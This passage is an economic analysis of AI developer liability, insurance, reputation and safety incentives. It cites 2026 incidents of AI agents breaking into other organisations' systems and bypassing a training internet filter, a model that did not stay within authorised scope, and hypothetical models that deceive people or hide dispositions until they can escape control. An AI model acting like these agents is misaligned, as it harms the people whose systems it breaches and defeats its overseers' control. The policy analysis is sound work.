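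Liability without a reporting duty can encourage developers to stay silent. Suppose a breach would cost a developer $10 million in damages if the victim learned who was responsible, and there is a 20% chance that the victim will find out unaided. A developer that says nothing expects to pay only $2 million. A penalty for concealment, on top of the damages, would have to exceed $40 million to make reporting cheaper, since the developer would pay it in only one case in five. Australia also expects to give companies that report promptly some protection from penalties, which would lower the cost of reporting.

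### The cost of a bad reputation

A developer can suffer from such incidents even if nobody wins a lawsuit. Customers may leave, employees may resign, and governments may trust it less. OpenAI also paused some of its work after the incidents.

These costs could justify the safety work in the example. The work falls $40 million a year short of paying for itself, and it reduces the yearly risk of the harm by four percentage points. If the harm would also cost the developer at least $1 billion in lost business and goodwill, the work becomes worthwhile. But this assumes that customers recover everything they lose. If contractual caps reduce their claims to almost nothing, the lost business and goodwill would have to be close to $5 billion.

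Customers may not react strongly to harm that fell on someone else. A company that is happy with its coding agent has no direct reason to switch developers just because another of the developer's agents broke into a foreign statistics portal. Switching also protects nobody if rival models behave the same way, as OpenAI's reply to California implies they might. The developer's employees may respond more strongly, since they can learn about incidents that the public never hears of. According to Sài Gòn Giải Phóng, California alleges that OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 of its more than 80 losses of control.

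The damage to relations with governments is easier to see. Australia is writing new laws, and several American states are suing. But the Australian laws would also apply to OpenAI's rivals, so OpenAI would bear only part of the cost of the new laws, even though its agent caused the incident.

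## Harms larger than the developer can pay

A large AI developer could probably pay for the $10 billion harm in the earlier examples. Suppose instead that a model has a 0.10% chance each year of causing a $10 trillion harm, and that safety work costing $1 billion a year would cut this chance to 0.05%. The work would prevent an average loss of $5 billion a year, far more than it costs. But a developer that can pay at most $1 trillion would save an average of only $0.5 billion a year in damages, which is less than the work costs. If avoiding damages is its only reason to do the work, it will skip it, even if every victim's claim would succeed.

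Such a developer is judgment-proof, meaning it can't pay the full damages it would owe, so the part it can't pay doesn't deter it. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) gives the example of someone with $30,000, who will treat an accident that makes him liable for $100,000 the same as one that makes him liable for $30,000.

### How limited assets weaken liability

Besides taking too little care, a judgment-proof company may do things it shouldn't do at all. In Shavell's example, an electric utility has only $100 million at stake, so it builds a nuclear plant that could cause billions of dollars in losses.

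The same can happen after a developer has done all the worthwhile safety work on a model. Suppose the model earns its developer $3 billion a year after all other costs, and customers gain nothing beyond what they pay. The remaining 0.05% risk costs the world an average of $5 billion a year, so the developer should wait for a safer design. But it expects to pay only $0.5 billion of that, so it releases the model.

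Shavell finds that negligence gives a judgment-proof company a stronger reason to take care than strict liability does. Under negligence, a developer that has done the safety work owes nothing, while one that has skipped it expects to lose 0.10% of $1 trillion, or $1 billion a year. The work therefore saves the developer $1 billion a year, just enough to cover its cost. Under strict liability, the work only makes the developer less likely to have to pay, so the developer would need $2 trillion to lose before the work paid for itself.

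Harms larger than the developer can pay complicate Weil's argument for strict liability. For these harms, negligence encourages precautions more than strict liability does, but it still does nothing to discourage developers from releasing a dangerous model.

A developer with less to lose has less financial reason to invest in safety. A start-up with $1 billion to lose would save only $500,000 a year by doing the $1 billion of safety work. Even a developer worth $1 trillion could pay victims much less than that, because most of its value is future profits that investors expect. Victims can't collect those profits, which a catastrophe could wipe out, though the prospect of losing them may still deter the developer.

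Shavell suggests extending liability to others who have money and some control over the company, such as its parent. This would make it harder for a developer to avoid liability by putting its riskiest work in a subsidiary with few assets. He also mentions criminal penalties, since a manager may fear prison even when the company has no more assets to lose.

### Why AI's largest risks are hard to insure

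An insurer normally estimates a risk from past losses, but the worst AI failures have not happened yet. Even ten years without a catastrophe would be almost no evidence that a developer has done its safety work. If the yearly risk is 0.10% without that work, the chance of ten such years is 99.0%, and halving the risk raises that chance only to 99.5%.

Failures may also happen together. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 businesses, each with a 1% chance a year of a $10 million loss. If the losses are independent, the insurer expects about ten claims a year, and the chance of more than 20 is below 1 in 500. If all the businesses use the same model and would all suffer the loss from the same fault, the insurer pays nothing in most years but has a 1% chance each year of owing $10 billion. The average loss is $100 million a year in both cases, but a single $10 billion loss could bankrupt the insurer.

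Ordinary software has already failed in this way. In July 2024 a faulty update from CrowdStrike, a security company, crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers.

Logue argues in *Enterprise Liability for (Some) AI* that in some cases AI companies should pay for the harm their products cause and include the cost in the price. One of his conditions is that the remaining risk of physical harm be idiosyncratic and insurable. The risk from a fault shared by every copy of a model would not meet that condition.

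Some harms would make it impossible to collect damages. Weil points out that no one could bring a lawsuit over human extinction, and that a lesser catastrophe might disrupt society so badly that courts stopped working. The developer's expected damages for such harms are zero, however much money it has.

### Four repairs compared

The table shows how much the $1 billion of safety work would save the developer each year under several rules. The figures assume that the developer knows the risks and that courts still function.

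| Rule | Developer's average yearly saving |
|---|---|
| Strict liability, with $1 trillion to lose | $0.5 billion |
| Punitive damages for near misses, with 1,000 near misses per catastrophe | $5 billion |
| Full insurance, if the premium reflects the safety work | $5 billion |
| Full insurance, if the premium ignores the safety work | Nothing |
| Industry pool, with each member paying at most $100 billion | $0.05 billion |
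| Free government cover for everything above $100 billion | $0.05 billion |

The two repairs that save the developer $5 billion would give it the right incentive, but they also require the most information.

### Punitive damages for near misses

Weil proposes that courts award punitive damages when an AI system does limited harm in a way that reveals a much larger risk. He imagines a system that runs a drug trial and, unable to recruit enough participants honestly, manipulates people into joining. Some suffer serious side effects and sue. Ordinary damages would compensate them, but the case also shows that the system deceives people in ways its makers did not intend. A system that better understood its situation might have hidden this disposition until it could do far more harm.

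If there are 1,000 near misses for every $10 trillion catastrophe, each near miss should cost the developer $10 billion in punitive damages. The developer would average one near miss a year without the safety work and one every two years with it, so the work would save it $5 billion a year.

If there are only ten near misses per catastrophe, each award would have to be $1 trillion, which is everything the developer has. Weil acknowledges that punitive damages are unlikely to be enough if near misses are that rare. He suggests that governments may then need to approve models before release, as the US Food and Drug Administration does with medicines.

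The proposal would also be hard for courts to apply. A judge or jury would have to estimate the probability and size of a catastrophe that did not happen. If the near miss caused $10 million in harm, a $10 billion award would be 1,000 times the compensation, far above the ratios that the US Supreme Court usually allows.

Someone must also sue before a court can treat an incident as a near miss, and Hugging Face chose not to sue OpenAI over the breach. The prospect of a $10 billion award would give developers a much stronger reason to conceal such incidents.

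Weil's proposal was partly a reply to Anthropic. In 2024 the company told California lawmakers that it preferred holding developers responsible for actual catastrophes over enforcing rules before any harm occurred. Weil agreed with the emphasis on deterrence, but objected that nobody could collect damages after the worst catastrophes, so deterrence had to come from smaller cases.

### Compulsory insurance

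A judgment-proof company has little reason to buy full insurance voluntarily. If the developer in the example bought $10 trillion of insurance, nine tenths of the premium would cover losses it would never have to pay itself. A law could require it to buy the insurance anyway.

Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, shows how requiring insurance can help. Someone with $100,000 in assets and a 1% chance of causing $1 million of harm expects to pay $1,000 if uninsured. If he must buy $500,000 of cover, the premium is $5,000, so he bears more of the cost of his activity. If the insurer can see how careful he is, reducing the risk by a tenth of a percentage point saves him $500 in premiums, compared with $100 in expected damages without insurance.

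If the insurer can't see how careful a developer is, insurance makes the developer less careful, because someone else will pay for the harm. The premium also leaves the developer with less money to lose. Requiring a minimum level of assets may then work better, since it keeps out developers with little at stake without making the rest less careful. Either requirement can also exclude worthwhile developers. A start-up with a safe and useful model might be unable to afford the premium or meet the asset requirement.

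A company insuring AI developers could check some of their safety work by demanding test results, sending in auditors and refusing to cover a developer that wouldn't cooperate. Unlike an auditor paid by the developer, the insurer would lose money if it were too lenient. But it couldn't base its premium on a disposition that nobody knows how to detect.

An insurer can be judgment-proof too. If it has $50 billion, it can lose only that much in a catastrophe, so it will not charge for any harm beyond that. Requiring $50 billion of cover could make a large difference to a start-up, but hardly any to a developer that already has $1 trillion to lose. Under the usual form of the insurance requirement that Shavell studied, a company with enough assets of its own need not buy insurance.

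Major insurers have tried to exclude AI-related liabilities from corporate policies, as Guerreiro and colleagues point out. In November 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that AIG, Great American and W. R. Berkley had asked American regulators for permission to offer such exclusions, though AIG said it had no plans at the time to use them. In January 2026 Verisk, a data company that supplies standard policy wording to many American insurers, made optional exclusions for generative AI available.

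Some insurers sell AI cover. Munich Re has insured the performance of AI systems since 2018, and underwriters at Lloyd's of London began offering cover for losses from faulty AI tools in 2025. The *Financial Times* reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had arranged up to $300 million of cover for new AI risks, although one of its sources said the figure was much lower. Even $300 million would cover only 3% of the $10 billion harm in the earlier examples and 0.003% of the $10 trillion harm.

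An executive at the insurance broker Aon told the newspaper that insurers could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million at one company, but not an AI provider's mistake that led to 1,000 or 10,000 losses at once. Breaches like those of summer 2026 give insurers some of the loss history they lack, but a few small losses at separate organisations are little help in estimating how many customers a shared fault could affect.

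Victims could also insure themselves. This would compensate them without making developers more careful, unless insurers then sued the developers. It might not make consumers more careful either. Logue observes that health and disability insurers don't adjust premiums for people's use of AI products, so consumers have no financial reason to choose safer ones.

### Pooled funds and the nuclear example

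The US Price-Anderson Act of 1957 sets out who pays when a nuclear accident causes more harm than one company can cover. The owner of a large nuclear plant must buy $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more, every operator contributes up to about $166 million for each of its reactors. Together, the two layers provide roughly $16 billion. The operators owe nothing beyond that, though Congress has promised to consider further help for victims.

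The pool makes far more money available to victims than one operator's insurance would. It also gives operators a reason to watch each other, since each would have to pay for an accident at another's plant. Kierans and colleagues note that capping liability does not limit the harm an accident can do, but they still see the Act as a possible model for AI, because developers might accept strict documentation and certification in return for a cap.

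A pool works less well when it has few members. If five frontier developers each promised up to $100 billion, the pool would cover at most 5% of the $10 trillion harm. If the promise replaces a developer's ordinary liability, the developer that causes the catastrophe loses $100 billion instead of $1 trillion, and the safety work saves it only $50 million a year. Even if all five could see the work and shared its cost, together they would save only $250 million a year.

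Weil objects to a cap for this reason. He thinks a cap makes sense only if the main purpose of liability is to compensate victims rather than prevent catastrophes. He also argues that nuclear regulators know how to make a power plant safe, so rules can provide the prevention that capped liability doesn't. Nobody yet knows how to write such rules for frontier AI.

But removing the cap would not give operators the money to pay. Japan's nuclear operators have unlimited liability, and at the time of the Fukushima disaster in 2011 they had to carry 120 billion yen of cover for each site. Compensation has since exceeded 10 trillion yen. Tepco, the plant's operator, could not have paid this alone, so the government provided the money through a special fund, to be repaid over many years, and took control of the company in 2012.

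### A government backstop

A government could promise in advance to pay for losses above a certain level. The United States did this for terrorism after the attacks of 11 September 2001, when insurers began excluding it from their policies. Under the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act of 2002, insurers must offer terrorism cover, and the federal government shares their losses after a large attack. The government can recover some of the money later through a charge on policyholders.

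A similar promise for AI could persuade insurers to cover moderate losses, because a single shared fault would no longer bankrupt them. Victims would also have a better chance of compensation, as long as the government could still pay.

But free government cover would make developers less careful. If the government pays for all harm above $100 billion, the safety work saves the developer as little as it would in the pool. Shavell notes a similar problem in banking, where deposit insurance that costs the same whatever the risk encourages banks to make risky loans.

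The government could instead charge each developer for the risk it creates. In the example, the fee for the whole $10 trillion risk would be $10 billion a year without the safety work and $5 billion with it. Unlike a private insurer, the government could collect the fee even if it could never pay the claim, so this could work even for catastrophes that would destroy the courts. But the government would need to know the size of the risk and whether the developer had done the safety work, and if it knew both, it could also just require the work.

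### Combining liability with testing

Regulation doesn't depend on how much a developer can pay, because it takes effect before the harm. But Shavell cautions that a regulator can require only the precautions it knows about, and that a company that follows the rules still doesn't pay for the remaining risk, so it may do too much of a risky activity.

The 2023 version of the model by Guerreiro and colleagues combines the two approaches. Suppose an algorithm would earn its developer $10 billion and is equally likely to be harmless or to do $40 billion of harm to others. The developer is liable for the harm but can't pay more than the $10 billion it earns. Releasing the algorithm to everyone at once leaves the developer with $10 billion if the algorithm is harmless and nothing if it is harmful, so the developer goes ahead even though the average harm, $20 billion, is twice the revenue.

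Now suppose a regulator requires the developer to test the algorithm on a few users first, and the trial shows whether it is harmful. If it is, the developer withdraws it, because damages would take all the revenue from a release and the developer would also suffer a little from the harm. Limited liability is enough after the trial because it only has to remove the profit from a release that the developer knows is harmful. Without any liability, the developer might release the algorithm despite the bad result.

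Guerreiro and colleagues conclude that combining mandatory testing with limited liability comes close to the best outcome if testing is cheap. Unlike regulatory approval alone, the combination also discourages developers from designing algorithms that are too risky. But the model assumes that testing reveals the harm perfectly and does almost no damage itself. A test might miss a hidden disposition, and it can do damage, as when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test.

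In a May 2026 version, which has not been peer reviewed, the same economists allow for developers who are more optimistic about the risk than the rest of society. Liability can then fail even when the developer can pay for all the harm. Suppose a developer could pay the full $10 trillion but believes the risk is a tenth of its true size. It will value the safety work at $0.5 billion a year, the same as the judgment-proof developer does.

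A tax on expected harm could correct for this optimism, but the government would have to know what each developer believed. Developers would have a reason to claim to be more pessimistic than they are, because more optimistic developers would owe more tax. Guerreiro and colleagues therefore recommend that a regulator decide whether a model needs a limited trial, and then use the results to approve or forbid a wider release. They cite Anthropic's restricted release of its Claude Mythos model in April 2026 as evidence that developers sometimes run such trials voluntarily.

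In this version, regulation does better than liability when developers underestimate the risk and nobody else can observe their beliefs. The comparison uses the regulator's beliefs as the standard. A regulator that is too pessimistic will forbid useful models, and one that shares the developers' optimism will approve dangerous ones. The main model also assumes the algorithm already exists, so it doesn't address the concern about riskier designs.

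### Treating extreme risk separately

Chen and Hua, in *Product Safety in the Age of AI*, study partly autonomous products, such as self-driving cars, that can cause both ordinary accidents and harm too large for the company to be held fully liable. They find that making the company pay more than the actual harm in ordinary accidents can be beneficial because it discourages the company from giving the AI too much autonomy. This benefit can outweigh any loss of research and development.

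According to Chen and Hua, a well-designed liability rule can produce the right amount of AI autonomy and of research that reduces AI's general risk. But when research is aimed at extreme risk, no liability rule is fully efficient, and regulation that limits the risk can do better. A likely reason is that having to pay damages for ordinary accidents gives a company an incentive to prevent only those accidents.

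In the trillion-dollar example, the $1 billion of safety work saves the developer $0.5 billion if it prevents only the catastrophe, so the developer will not do it. If the work also prevents $0.6 billion a year of ordinary harm that the developer would have to pay for, it saves $1.1 billion in total, and the developer will do it.

### Would a catastrophe give any warning?

Ordinary liability might prevent even catastrophes that developers couldn't pay for, if large failures have the same causes as small ones. Having to pay for the small failures would give developers a reason to fix those causes. The breaches of 2026 offer some support for this argument. An agent that escapes a badly isolated test and breaks into one company might, with greater abilities, break into a power grid. Better isolation would make both less likely.

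But some catastrophes might happen without a smaller failure first that the developer could pay for. The clearest case is a model that behaves well until it has a chance to escape human control. Damages for ordinary misconduct would not help prevent this, because the model would not have misbehaved before. Like pressure from customers, such damages might even lead to models that hide their faults.

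Misuse can also lead to a catastrophe without smaller lawsuits coming first. Someone who tries to make a biological weapon with a model's help and fails may injure nobody, so nobody can sue. If a newer model gives better instructions, the first successful attempt may be a catastrophe. Only someone who had seen the conversations would have been warned by the earlier failures.

A third possibility is a dormant fault in every copy of a model. Customers might use the model safely for months until an unusual event, such as a financial panic, led all the copies to make the same mistake at once. A record of few claims would not reveal the fault beforehand, though testing might.

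Regulators can act on incidents that hurt nobody, but they don't always. In September 1977 a valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio, and the operators mistakenly cut off emergency cooling water. They recovered in time, and no one was injured. The regulator knew about the incident but did not make sure that operators at other plants learned from it. Eighteen months later, a valve stuck open at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, the operators made the same mistake, and about half of the reactor's core melted.

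## The market when neither condition holds

Contracts and courts leave AI developers liable for only part of the harm they can cause, and buyers of a closed model can verify little of the safety work behind it. In the standard model, a market with neither liability nor verifiability never serves buyers efficiently (Dulleck and Kerschbamer 2006, Proposition 4). The seller can bill for the costly treatment whichever treatment she provides, and nobody can make her pay for a failure. She therefore gives every buyer the cheap treatment, which costs her less, and charges for the costly one.

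Buyers expect sellers to undertreat. In the worked example, the cheap treatment gives a buyer an even chance of gaining 10, so he will pay up to 5 for it. A single seller charges 5, while competing sellers charge only what the treatment costs them, 2. In both cases the buyer and seller together gain 3, compared with 6 under honest treatment, so undertreatment loses them 3. A seller can't fix this by promising honest treatment, because buyers know she would save 4 on every major problem by breaking the promise.

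Buyers stay in the market as long as v ≥ (c + d)/(1 − h), where d is the cost of a diagnosis. With free diagnosis, this threshold is 4 in the example. The threshold was higher in the laboratory markets, because a buyer and seller together received 3.2 if they did not trade. If a solved problem had been worth 11 instead of 10, a visit to a dishonest seller would have created an average surplus of 3.5, and theory would have predicted that every buyer would trade. Sellers would have been no more honest, and every major problem would still have gone unsolved. If a solution were worth 100, a single seller could charge 50, and undertreatment would waste 48 per buyer.

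A booming market doesn't prove that providers are honest. People may pay for a chatbot because even a lightly tested model that does little computation is worth more to them than its price. Growth doesn't prove dishonesty either, since an honest market would also grow.

Proposition 4 assumes that a buyer can at least tell that he received some treatment. If he can't, the seller provides none, and the market disappears however much buyers value a solution. A chatbot's user can see that he received an answer, so he knows the provider did some computation. But he can't see whether the developer did any safety work, and he may keep buying without it because the answers are useful. If nothing else restrained the developer, it would do only the safety work that the product needs in order to sell.

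### Repeat customers

Dulleck and Kerschbamer suggest that sellers may stay honest to protect their reputation or to keep customers who will need them again. Suppose a buyer always notices when his problem goes unsolved, and then leaves for good. A seller who undertreats him saves 4. If she charges a flat price of 8, honest treatment earns her an average of 4 per visit, so one expected future visit is just enough to keep her honest. At a price of 5, she earns an average of 1 per visit and needs to expect four future visits. At a price of 4, she earns nothing on average from honest treatment, so no number of future visits is enough.

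Repeat business therefore keeps sellers honest only if prices leave them a profit worth protecting, and competition tends to remove that profit. Buyers must also notice failures. If they notice only one in ten, the seller needs ten expected visits at a price of 8 and forty at a price of 5.

Customers also reward results they like, which may not be accurate. *How Do Consumers Motivate Experts?* reports that California drivers were 30% more likely to return to a vehicle emissions inspection firm that had passed them than to one that had failed them. A firm's overall failure rate also affected demand. Other people breathe the exhaust but have no say in which firm inspects the car. Customers of AI developers may similarly prefer the model that refuses the fewest requests, even if some of those requests endanger other people.

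### How a reputation wears out or recovers

A reputation gives a seller less reason to make an effort once buyers are sure of her. Wolitzky (2024), in *Reputation in Markets*, describes a model by George Mailath and Larry Samuelson in which a firm is either competent or inept. Only a competent firm can make the effort that improves quality, and a new firm occasionally takes over without buyers noticing. Buyers judge the firm by its past quality.

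If takeovers never happen, a competent firm with a long good record can stop trying, because one bad result will hardly change buyers' minds. Buyers foresee this, so a good reputation stops being valuable and nobody works to build one. If a takeover happens every period, effort is pointless because the record reveals nothing about the current firm. Effort can survive between these extremes if it is cheap enough. Even then, there is another equilibrium in which buyers expect no effort and the firm makes none. (These results apply when a firm's effort depends only on its current reputation.)

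AI developers replace their models often, and buyers can't be sure that a new model will behave like the last one, so developers have to keep earning buyers' trust. But the old model's record is useful evidence about the new one only if the developer's staff and methods have stayed much the same.

How buyers learn also matters. *Reputation for Quality* (Board and Meyer-ter-Vehn, 2009) compares markets where buyers learn from breakthroughs with markets where they learn from breakdowns. A firm works hardest when its reputation is poor if buyers learn from breakthroughs, but if they learn from breakdowns, it works hardest when its reputation is good because it has the most to lose. In the simplest version of the model, only a low-quality firm can have a breakdown, and it never invests again after one.

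Buyers learn about AI coding ability partly from breakthroughs, such as a model that finishes a task no other could, but they learn about safety mostly from breakdowns. A trusted developer should therefore have a strong reason to prevent breakdowns, as long as they become public, while a developer that most people already distrust has less reason.

### When concern for reputation makes service worse

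*Bad Reputation* (Ely and Välimäki, 2003) presents a model in which concern for reputation can destroy a market that would otherwise work. A mechanic sees a series of customers, each of whom comes once. Half of their cars need a tune-up and half need a new engine. The mechanic is probably good, meaning he gains whenever the customer gains, but there is a small chance that he is bad and always replaces the engine. Customers can see his past repairs, but not which repairs the cars needed.

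Suppose customers would stop coming after five new engines in a row. A good mechanic who has just installed four may then see a fifth car that needs one. Installing it would lose him his business, while a useless tune-up would prove that he is not the bad type. The fifth customer foresees this and stays away. Installing the fourth engine would then lose him his business, so the fourth customer stays away too, and the same reasoning applies back to the first.

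The mechanic's temptation to do a useless tune-up depends on how much he cares about future customers. Suppose the right repair gains him and the customer 100 each, and the wrong one loses them 150 each. A useless tune-up leaves him 250 worse off today than the right repair would, but it keeps future customers coming, each worth 100 to him. He gains overall if he values each customer at more than 71% of the one before. In Wolitzky's version of the proof, such a mechanic never gets hired if customers always return to a mechanic they know to be good. Without that assumption, he may get some work, but his average gain falls towards zero as he becomes more patient.

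*When is Reputation Bad?* (Ely, Fudenberg and Levine, 2008) traces the problem to two features. Customers can stay away, and if they do, the mechanic can't show later customers that he is honest. And any service good enough to attract customers can look like the work of a bad mechanic. The problem persists even if later customers also learn how the repairs turned out, unless that information is perfectly accurate.

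Some mechanics may do the right repair regardless of how it affects their reputation. With the numbers above, customers always come if they believe more than 20% of mechanics are like this. But when these honest mechanics and bad ones are both rare, the market recovers only if the honest ones far outnumber the bad ones.

An AI provider that charges by the token could face the same temptation. If users suspect it of padding its bills, it may try to prove its honesty by using too little computation on a hard question. A developer suspected of exaggerating dangers for publicity might likewise release a model it should hold back. The theory describes the direction of these pressures, but it doesn't predict that the market will collapse. Ely and Välimäki show that the loss can be avoided when customers also have long-run objectives, and many businesses buy AI from the same developer for years.

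### Certification that few buyers understand

If buyers can't judge quality themselves, an honest developer might pay someone to certify it. Zhang and colleagues show in their unreviewed preprint how certification can fail even when every certificate is true.

Two firms each choose between a reliable and an unreliable model. The reliable one makes fewer errors, but it is slower, costs more to run and requires a fixed investment, F. A firm that invests can also buy certification. Spending more on certification increases the number of buyers who understand the certificate, while the remaining buyers judge only by price and speed. The firms then compete on price.

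The outcome depends on how F, the investment needed to become reliable, compares with two thresholds. F_H is the most a firm would invest to become the only reliable provider, and F_L is the most it would invest to match a reliable rival. Both firms can remain unreliable when F is at least F_H, and both can be reliable when F is at most F_L. When F lies between the two thresholds, only one firm becomes reliable if F_H is the higher one. If F_L is higher, the market can settle on either two reliable firms or two unreliable ones.

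For illustration, suppose a reliable model saves the average user $30 in errors, while its slowness costs the user $2 and running it costs the firm an extra $4. The most loyal users would pay $10 more to stay with their provider. Raising the share of buyers who understand the certificate by 10 percentage points costs 55 cents per user, and the cost rises with the square of the increase. The table shows the outcome for different values of F, in dollars per user.

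| Outcome | 20% of buyers understand certificates at the start | 60% understand them at the start |
|---|---|---|
| Both firms reliable | Below $0.50 | Below $3.94 |
| Either both reliable or both unreliable | $0.50 to $0.95 | Does not occur |
| One reliable, one unreliable | Does not occur | $3.94 to $5.78 |
| Both firms unreliable | Above $0.95 | Above $5.78 |

Suppose F is $2 and 20% of buyers understand certificates at the start. A firm that became reliable would raise this share to 30% and win 55% of the market. It would earn $3.50 per user in the market after all costs, compared with $5 if it stayed unreliable, so neither firm invests. Yet users and firms together would gain about $10.60 per user if one firm invested. Zhang and colleagues call this a quality trap. The reliable model benefits everyone who uses it, but only the minority who understand the certificate will pay more for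 it.

The preprint compares three remedies. Simpler, standardised certificates would help more buyers recognise quality. If 60% of buyers understood them at the start, both firms would invest the $2. Liability works even if no buyers understand the certificates. If an unreliable firm expected to pay $5 more in damages per user than a reliable one, both firms would again invest. A minimum standard could forbid the unreliable model, which in the example would bring a total gain of $20 per user. But for casual users who lose only $8 from the extra errors, a standard would cost more than it was worth. Zhang and colleagues therefore prefer standards that depend on the use.

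The model's assumptions about buyers may be too pessimistic. Buyers who can't read a certificate ignore it, but a real hospital could hire an adviser or copy the choice of a better-informed hospital. The assumptions about certificates are more optimistic, since certificates always give an AI model's true reliability. Such a certificate is evidence of the result, which is more than the verifiability condition requires, and nobody can yet issue one with confidence for hidden dispositions.

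### Effort moves to the qualities buyers can see

Better information about one quality can make another worse. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, give the example of paying teachers by their students' test scores. Critics of such schemes feared that teachers would spend less time encouraging curiosity and creative thinking, which the tests didn't measure. Similarly, a factory worker paid per item may produce more items of lower quality, or neglect his machine.

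When a worker cares only about how much he works in total, and not which tasks he works on, rewarding one task draws his attention away from the others. The harder it is to measure one task, the weaker the rewards should be for the tasks that compete with it. The best contract may be a fixed wage, with no reward for performance on any task.

Suppose a developer has 100 researchers to divide between coding ability, which buyers can see, and safety, which they mostly can't. Each kind of work is worth the square root of the number of people doing it, so an equal split would be best. If buyers pay half as much for an improvement in safety as for an equally valuable one in coding, the developer assigns 20 people to safety. If a new benchmark then gives buyers better information about coding ability and makes them twice as responsive to it, the developer assigns only 6.

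An employer can avoid this problem by paying a fixed wage, but nobody sets the terms for a whole market. A developer could more easily copy another of Holmstrom and Milgrom's remedies, which is to group easily measured tasks into one job and hard-to-measure tasks into another, with stronger incentives for the first. For example, it could give safety researchers separate managers and pay that doesn't depend on sales. However, its executives would still decide how many people to assign to each group.

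The conflict is weaker when the same work improves both qualities, as when a developer trains a coding agent not to lie about what it has finished. But no customer sees the results when a developer searches for rare dangerous dispositions, and that search uses researchers and chips that could otherwise improve the product.

### Honest sellers and developers that use their own models

Some sellers are honest without any reward, as 27% were in the laboratory market with neither condition. Competition makes honesty expensive. Honest treatment costs an average of 4 in the worked example, while cheating costs 2, and buyers who can't tell honest sellers from dishonest ones will pay both the same price. An honest seller who could earn 1.6 by staying out of the market needs a price of at least 5.6. Buyers who could also earn 1.6 by staying out will pay that only if they believe that at least 44%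 of sellers are honest. Even then, dishonest sellers can undercut that price. A developer with large profits can therefore bear the cost of honesty more easily than one in a price war.

A seller may also be able to remove her temptation to cheat. Dulleck and Kerschbamer discuss a model by Winand Emons in which a single expert pays for her capacity in advance. If buyers can see that she has enough capacity to treat everyone properly, they trust her, because using that capacity costs her nothing extra. If they can't, they stay away. A developer could similarly reserve staff and chips for safety work and let outsiders confirm that they exist. But it could later use the same chips to serve customers, so outsiders would have to keep checking.

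Developers also use their own models to write code and do research. The developer is then both seller and buyer, so it knows how much work went into the model and suffers from some of its faults. This gives it a good reason to fix an agent that wastes its engineers' time, but a much weaker reason to prevent harm to others. If 5% of the $10 billion harm in the earlier examples fell on the developer's own business, the $200 million of safety work would save it only $20 million a year.

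### Pauses, a shelved model and a changed pledge

Developers would never delay a profitable model for safety if they had no scruples and customers, courts and regulators gave them no reason to be careful. Several did so in 2026. A delay can have more than one motive, but different motives would leave different evidence.

| Reason for the delay | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| Buyers | Delays follow lost customers or buyers' demands, and concern faults that customers would notice |
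| Legal exposure | Delays concern harms for which someone could sue, and lawyers' advice precedes them |
| Regulators | Delays follow official inquiries, and developers beyond the regulators' reach don't delay |
| Conviction | The developer gives up revenue over a fault that outsiders would neither notice nor punish, even if rivals continue |

The clearest evidence of commercial pressure is Anthropic's decision in February 2026 to drop its unconditional pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. The pledge was part of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the precautions its models require. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. No buyer could have enforced the old pledge, and Anthropic could have lost customers by keeping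 it.

Conviction could lead to the same change. A developer that considers itself more careful than its rivals may think that pausing would only put a less careful company in front. In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the industry to coordinate its pace, which fits this explanation, although a company that feared falling behind would also want its rivals to slow down. If Anthropic gained a clear lead and then found that its safeguards were inadequate, its response would distinguish the two explanations, because a company acting on conviction would pause.

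After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, the company paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on models it was preparing to release, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). In reinforcement learning, a model learns from rewards for its actions. OpenAI also held back its largest planned training run until 28 August. Six days later it began to release GPT-6 Astra.

Every explanation in the table fits this pause. Customers had seen the news, and state attorneys general demanded answers that month. Nobody had sued over the breach yet, but a lawsuit over a second one would have been harder to defend because OpenAI now knew of the danger. Its managers may also have been alarmed. The simplest version of Board and Meyer-ter-Vehn's model fits less well, since it predicts less safety work after a breakdown and OpenAI did more. Either the breach had not destroyed OpenAI's reputation,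 or the company had other reasons to act. Internal messages could show which considerations came first, and California's lawsuit may make some of them public.

Anthropic responded similarly. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published a month after it disclosed its own models' breaches, the company reported that it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. It did this without the old pledge, so dropping that pledge did not rule out pausing. But it paused only particular activities that had already gone wrong or might soon do so, and did not pause the development of more capable models.

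Press Trust of India reports in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) that on 20 September an agent got past an internet filter during training and sent questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run, then went further and paused all other training, evaluation and tool use by its most capable models. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to incidents over the summer in which agents had probed US government websites. A pause over the filter bypass would suggest caution beyond what the law required, since the bypass seems to have done little harm. Fear of regulators is a more natural explanation if the probing of government websites prompted the pause.

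OpenAI then shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Reuters, in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026), attributes the decision to tests in which the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope. Shelving a finished model is expensive, and OpenAI did it before customers had a chance to complain about the model.

Customers would probably have complained soon, since an agent that exceeds its instructions may delete their files or spend their money. A developer that cared only about repeat business might therefore have shelved the model too. The decision would be better evidence of conviction if the fault had been invisible to customers and dangerous only to others.

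A developer also loses less by shelving a release than it appears to if it can still use the model itself, as OpenAI did with the unreleased model that wrote its October manuscripts. Withholding a model protects customers, but not anyone the developer's own agents might attack.

The pauses themselves are a credence good for outsiders, who can't easily confirm that training stopped or judge whether two weeks was long enough. They hear about the pauses that developers announce, but not about the times a developer found a similar fault and carried on. OpenAI took about four weeks to notify Australia of the Medicare breach, which makes this a real concern. Evaluators inside a company could check whether a pause happened, and whether it ended because the fault was fixed or because a rival had released something better.

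### Do commercial incentives already reward safety?

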